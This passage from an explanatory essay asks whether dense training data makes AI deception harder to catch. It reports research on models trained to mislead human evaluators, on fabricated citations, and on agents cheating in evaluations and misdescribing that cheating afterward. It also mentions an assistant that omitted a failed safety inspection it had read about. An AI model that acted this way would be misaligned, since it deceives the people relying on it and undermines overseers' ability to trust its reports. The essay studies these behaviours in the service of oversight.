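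An AI judge that doesn't check whether cited sources exist may reward fabrication. Naboulsi trained simple judges on surface features, such as the number and format of citations. The judges had no information about whether the sources existed. Given answers from a base model and its post-trained version, the judges chose the post-trained one about 86% of the time, mainly because it cited more. Post-trained models also fabricated far more citations, especially when the prompt asked for sources.

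Another kind of tool uses a model's internal activity instead of its text. Naboulsi trained a classifier to separate real from fabricated citations using the activity recorded as one small model processed them. On new questions, it scored 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It did about as well on questions about obscure or nonexistent sources, so it doesn't seem to depend on the topic being well documented. But a classifier trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance on citations. Using this method for diagnoses or legal arguments would probably require many examples already known to be right or wrong, as well as access to the model's internals.

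### Work with no answer to look up

Research proposals are much harder to check than references. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety proposals and compared their choices with experts' verdicts. Across 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for a human. When Sarah Wang (2026) reran the test in November for *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, two newer models scored near chance and a third scored below it.

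With 92 pairs, guessing would often score anywhere from 40% to 60%, so the differences between models mean little. Still, the newer models showed no clear progress, although AI research is a data-rich field. One reason may be that published papers mostly describe the research a group chose to pursue and seldom explain why it dropped its other ideas. A model can therefore train on a huge number of papers that contain few examples of the judgment TASTE measures.

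The experts' verdicts are also an imperfect standard, since good researchers disagree about what is promising. A model's judgment might sometimes be right when it differs from the experts'. The basic difficulty with judging such work is that it could take years of research to find out.

### Is checkability the better explanation?

A recent proof shows how well oversight can work when a reliable check exists. The newsletter Understanding AI (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, in November 2026. He found it with Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) report in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. Reading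 it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take more than a year and a half, yet the communities certified it as correct the day after its release, following several independent checks.

Lean accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from definitions, axioms and earlier results, however persuasive the explanation. People still have to confirm that the final statement in Lean is the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof doesn't rely on an extra assumption, but this takes far less reading than the proof itself. Lean also has much less public code than a popular language such as Python. It therefore combines fairly sparse training data with very strong oversight.

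Tests do something similar for ordinary programs, though less completely. For *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia and colleagues collected Python programs with bugs that standard tests had exposed, then selected 325 in which GPT-4 had found nothing wrong when it read the code. Because they selected the programs this way, the sample doesn't show how often AI readers miss bugs in general, but it does show that a test can catch what a reader overlooks. However, a test covers only the cases somebody thought to include, and it reveals little about whether a program is easy to maintain.

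Python also allows a comparison within a single data-rich field. Two programmers agreed 97% of the time on whether a program worked. When an argument reached the right verdict for the wrong reasons, their accounts of the flaw matched only 26% of the time, and the best model in the 2026 version matched just 40%. The amount of text about Python is the same in both tasks, but a program's behavior is easier to check than someone's reasoning about it.

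Agreement between experts is a rough measure of how easily answers can be checked, because experts should agree more often when there is a clear way to settle a question. The table gives the 2025 figures from *FindTheFlaws*. The last column corrects for chance with the same kind of formula as the similarity measure above, so 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement.

| What the experts judged | Agreement | Corrected for chance |
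|---|---|---|
| Whether a Python program works | 97% | 0.93 |
| Whether a sentence about Lojban is flawed | 84% | 0.66 |
| Whether a sentence about surgery is flawed | 80% | 0.58 |
| Whether a sentence about law is flawed | 80% | 0.52 |
| Which answer to a difficult medical question is right | 61% | 0.51 |

Lojban ranks second in checkability despite having the least training data, probably because it has a formal grammar. A program called a parser can test whether a Lojban sentence is grammatical, and the researchers used one to prepare their questions. Medicine and law have far more text, but their experts often disagree about difficult cases. The order is only suggestive, since the tasks differ and the researchers chose hard medical questions. Agreement among experts also doesn't guarantee that an answer is correct, because they can all have learned the same mistake.

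Some fields have both dense training data and output that is easy to check. Large fields can afford to build testing tools and databases, as programming and biomedicine have done. Automatic checks also help in training models, so errors should be rarer in checkable work as well as easier to catch. But some work can't be checked this way, however much has been written about it. There is an enormous amount of advice about managing staff, for example, but a manager can't test whether a particular suggestion will work without acting on it. The manager could ask an AI model to judge the suggestion, but that model was probably trained on the same advice.

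Premise 3 is therefore weakest for work like tested code, where tools can catch many errors however convincing the output is. It is more plausible for open-ended advice, where the main tool is another model. A single document often contains both kinds of work. In a legal memo, software can confirm that a cited case exists, and a lawyer can read the case to see whether it supports the argument. Neither check shows whether the client should settle, and a reader who knows that every citation has passed may be less inclined to question the advice on settling.

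## Deception where the model is most competent

Premise 2 also covers deception, though the evidence so far has been about errors. More training text about a field tends to make ordinary errors rarer, but it doesn't stop a model from misleading people about things it has information on.

Nobody can observe a model's intentions, but a practical way to tell deception from error is to ask the model the same question in a neutral setting. Suppose a model almost always gives the right maximum dose of a painkiller when someone simply asks for it, but gives a higher dose when it writes for the company that sells the drug. Missing knowledge can't explain the difference. If the model gets the dose wrong in both settings, it probably never learned the right one.

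As ordinary errors become rarer, deception makes up a larger share of the remaining bad outputs. As an invented example, suppose a model deceives people in 0.5% of its outputs in every field, and makes ordinary errors in 2% of them in a data-rich field and 30% in a data-poor one. Deception then accounts for one in five bad outputs in the data-rich field, but only about one in 60 in the data-poor field. The low error rate in data-rich fields could therefore mislead a reviewer. An ordinary error needs correcting, while a deception is a reason to distrust the rest of the model's work. A reviewer who treats every falsehood as an ordinary error will misjudge a larger share of them in the data-rich field.

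### From knowledge to deception

The argument that dense data makes deception harder to catch runs in four steps:

1. A model can deceive people only about things it has information on, and it has more information in data-rich fields.
2. A falsehood has to sound right to people in the field, and dense data gives a model more examples of what does.
3. More text about a field doesn't reduce a model's tendency to deceive, which comes mainly from how developers train and instruct it.
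4. Reviewers don't learn enough from the same literature to keep up with the model.

If all four steps hold, reviewers will miss a larger share of deceptions in data-rich fields, and deception won't be any rarer there to make up for it.

The first step is true almost by definition, but the information doesn't have to come from training. In the earlier example, the purchasing assistant had read about the failed safety inspection in a document before leaving it out. It could have made the same omission in an industry with hardly any published text. Models that work with a company's files and email have plenty of such information, however much training data exists for the field.

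A model can also mislead people without knowing the truth, by arguing well for a guess. Such bluffing seems to explain much of the results of the best-known experiment on the subject.

### Training for approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024; published at ICLR 2025) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards what raters approve of, makes wrong answers harder to catch. In one task, a small model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a second small model wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. The training based rewards on an automatic imitation of human judgment instead of correctness.

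The researchers then hired 35 freelancers, who had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students, who had ten minutes for each program. The evaluators didn't know whether an output came from before or after the training. The table gives their miss rates on problems that the model got wrong both times.

| Task and source of the reward | Miss rate before training | Miss rate after training |
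|---|---|---|
| Reading, imitation of judgments on the same kind of question | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, imitation of chatbot users' preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, the two easiest tests for each problem | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After the training, evaluators missed the models' wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points on reading and 18 on programming, while the models' accuracy barely changed. Evaluators judging programs spent slightly longer on the output from after the training, so the increase wasn't due to less effort. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, accuracy improved and the models' wrong answers fooled people far less often.

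Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found major bugs in the code. During training, the software cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model, which stood in for the human judge, was never given the passage, so its scores could reflect how right an argument sounded but not whether it was right. In the programming task, the software cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

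They then corrected one of the three set-ups, the reading task that used chatbot users' preferences. They gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and let the model reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer rose without a rise in accuracy, as it had in the original. When they kept the newer model but again shortened the passages and withheld them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the reward still did not rise at the expense of accuracy. The original result may therefore have depended partly on the older model.

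Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information on purpose, because real raters often lack time to read a long text, but their paper hadn't mentioned this. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or correct the other two set-ups. They accept the general concern that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

This criticism doesn't affect the evaluators' miss rates, because bugs in the training don't change how people judged the results. The experiment still shows that training can make wrong answers much more convincing without making a model more accurate. But it is now weak evidence that ordinary training does this, since a competent developer would try to avoid such bugs. The criticism weakens the programming result less, because most of the problem descriptions were intact, but that experiment needs to be repeated with complete descriptions.

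The bugs matter to the argument about density because the reading model learned to mislead people when it usually lacked the information to answer. Most of its false arguments were therefore bluffs, not deception in the sense used here. Once the model and its judge both had the passage, being right was apparently the easiest way to earn the reward. Dense training data could have the same benefit in a real field, since a model that can answer correctly has less need to bluff. But a model is only rewarded for being right if raters can recognize the right answer and don't prefer a more welcome one.

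Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had purposely trained to write flawed programs, but did little better than chance on their own. The method may not transfer between models. Or their model may have had no internal record of its programs being wrong, as one would expect if the flaws were ordinary errors that happened to look good.

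### Persuasion and accuracy

Larger experiments have measured how persuasion and accuracy change together. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 UK adults talk with one of 19 models, most of which argued for an assigned position on one of 707 political issues. The researchers measured how far people's opinions moved and rated the accuracy of 466,769 factual claims, using software they had checked against professional fact-checkers.

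Some results support the idea that knowledge makes a model more convincing. Among open models with identical post-training, a tenfold increase in pre-training compute was associated with an extra 1.8 percentage points of opinion change. The larger models' claims were also more accurate. However, compute depends on both model size and the amount of training text, and it covers all subjects at once, so it is only a distant proxy for training density.

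Post-training could make a model more persuasive but less accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 3.5 points more than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. Hackenburg and colleagues treat the two versions as the same size and as differing only in post-training. If they are right, a lack of training text can't explain the drop. The newer version was also less accurate when told to argue with facts and evidence: 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

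This supports the third step, because models with the same knowledge can differ greatly in how much they mislead people. But the false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it made slightly more false claims and was no more persuasive. The number of checkable claims, true or false, did predict persuasion. When told to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten otherwise, and it may have run short of well-supported ones. That would be closer to carelessness than to deception, though it still leaves a reader with far more to check.

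*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) more cleanly separates persuasion toward true answers from persuasion toward false ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and human persuaders, who had an incentive to succeed, tried to talk quiz takers into either the right answer or a wrong one. Claude was more persuasive than the humans in both directions, and quiz scores rose when it argued for right answers and fell when it argued for wrong ones. A capable model can therefore argue effectively for a falsehood on request, but the study doesn't show how often a model would do so without being asked, or whether it would succeed more often in data-rich subjects.

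### Does a more capable model cheat more?

Tests of cheating give some idea of how often models misbehave when nobody asks them to. Cheating here means reaching a goal in a way the task doesn't allow. It overlaps with deception, but a model may also cheat without deceiving anyone, by misunderstanding the rules or breaking them openly.

In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its tests of hacking skills, where models have to stay within set limits. Every model sometimes tried to cheat, but the rate did not consistently rise or fall with capability. If knowledge alone made models more likely to break rules, more capable models should have cheated more often. AISI thinks the details of training largely shape the behavior. When asked about their cheating afterwards, the models described it as wrong less than half the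 time, so a reviewer can't rely on a model's own account. These results cover only one subject, and the automatic monitor may have missed some attempts, possibly more of those by capable models.

Rates also vary widely between models. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

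Leading models probably train on much of the same public text, so a spread this wide suggests that other parts of their development matter more. But these figures are averages over all the scenarios, so they can't be used to tell whether a model cheats more in data-rich fields.

They also don't establish that the tendency to deceive is the same in every field, as the invented figures above assumed. Developers can reward working code with an automatic test, but they often have to reward advice according to how much people like it. Training could therefore make a model more likely to mislead people in advice than in code, although there is plenty of text about both. The tendency would then depend on how easily the output can be checked rather than on how dense the training data is. The consequences of deception also depend on how easily it can be checked. AISI considers successful cheating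 especially dangerous where success is hard to verify, for example in AI safety research.

### Reviewers who know the truth too

The obvious objection to this argument is that fields with dense training data also have many people who know them. If a model gave the wrong standard dose of a common drug, doctors who prescribe that drug every week would probably notice.

*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) allows a partial test because it breaks its results down by subject. In the experiment, 205 people saw exam-style questions from seven subject areas, each with an answer and a short explanation by an AI model. Each person saw ten correct answers and 30 wrong ones, and rated their trust in each from 1 to 7. In most cases, people said they had relied on the explanation, and in those cases average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference too small to distinguish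 from chance. People kept the most trust in misleading explanations that resembled expert communication. This is some of the most direct support for premise 2.

The differences between subjects don't follow training density. Participants trusted right answers more than wrong ones in mathematics and logic (average trust of 4.98 and 3.95), social science and law (5.04 and 3.92), and politics and history (5.00 and 3.71). In biology and medicine, they trusted the wrong answers more. Law, history and medicine all have enormous literatures, yet the result for medicine was the reverse of the results for law and history. Participants' prior knowledge is a more likely explanation, since most adults know more history than pharmacology. In mathematics, they could also work out some answers for themselves.

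The results for people who relied on their own knowledge give only limited support to the reply about expert reviewers. Their average trust was 5.76 for right answers and 4.47 for wrong ones, a much wider gap than among people who relied on the explanation. But almost all of the extra gap comes from higher trust in right answers. Their trust in wrong answers was only 0.06 points lower than that of the people who relied on the explanation, possibly because some were sure of something false and were pleased that the model's answer matched their belief. People also relied on their own knowledge for only about a fifth of the wrong answers.

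These results don't show how professionals would do. The participants came from a US university and an online work platform, and the more educated ones were more skeptical and relied more on what they knew. Participants also rated their trust in answers rather than deciding whether to accept them, so the study doesn't provide a miss rate. Fan and colleagues first removed the least trustworthy-sounding explanations, which probably made the wrong answers more convincing than a model's usual mistakes.

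The reply is strongest for a field's central facts, which thousands of people know, and weaker for details. A cardiologist has read a small part of the literature on the heart, while a large model may have trained on most of what is publicly available. Ordinary errors occur where the model's knowledge runs out, which has no particular connection to what the reviewer knows, but a deception can concern anything within the model's knowledge, including the large part that the reviewer doesn't share. The chance of catching a deception therefore depends on the gap between the model's knowledge and the reviewer's. That gap could be wider in a data-rich field, even if its reviewers know far more than those elsewhere, but none of these studies measured it.

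Omissions are much harder to detect in a large literature. If a rare disease has had only two drug trials, a specialist will notice when a summary mentions just one. Nobody expects a summary to mention all 300 trials of a common blood pressure drug, so even an expert could miss a one-sided selection in which every statement is true. A reviewer can at least check a medical summary against a public register of trials, but a manager reading advice on how to handle a difficult employee has no such list.
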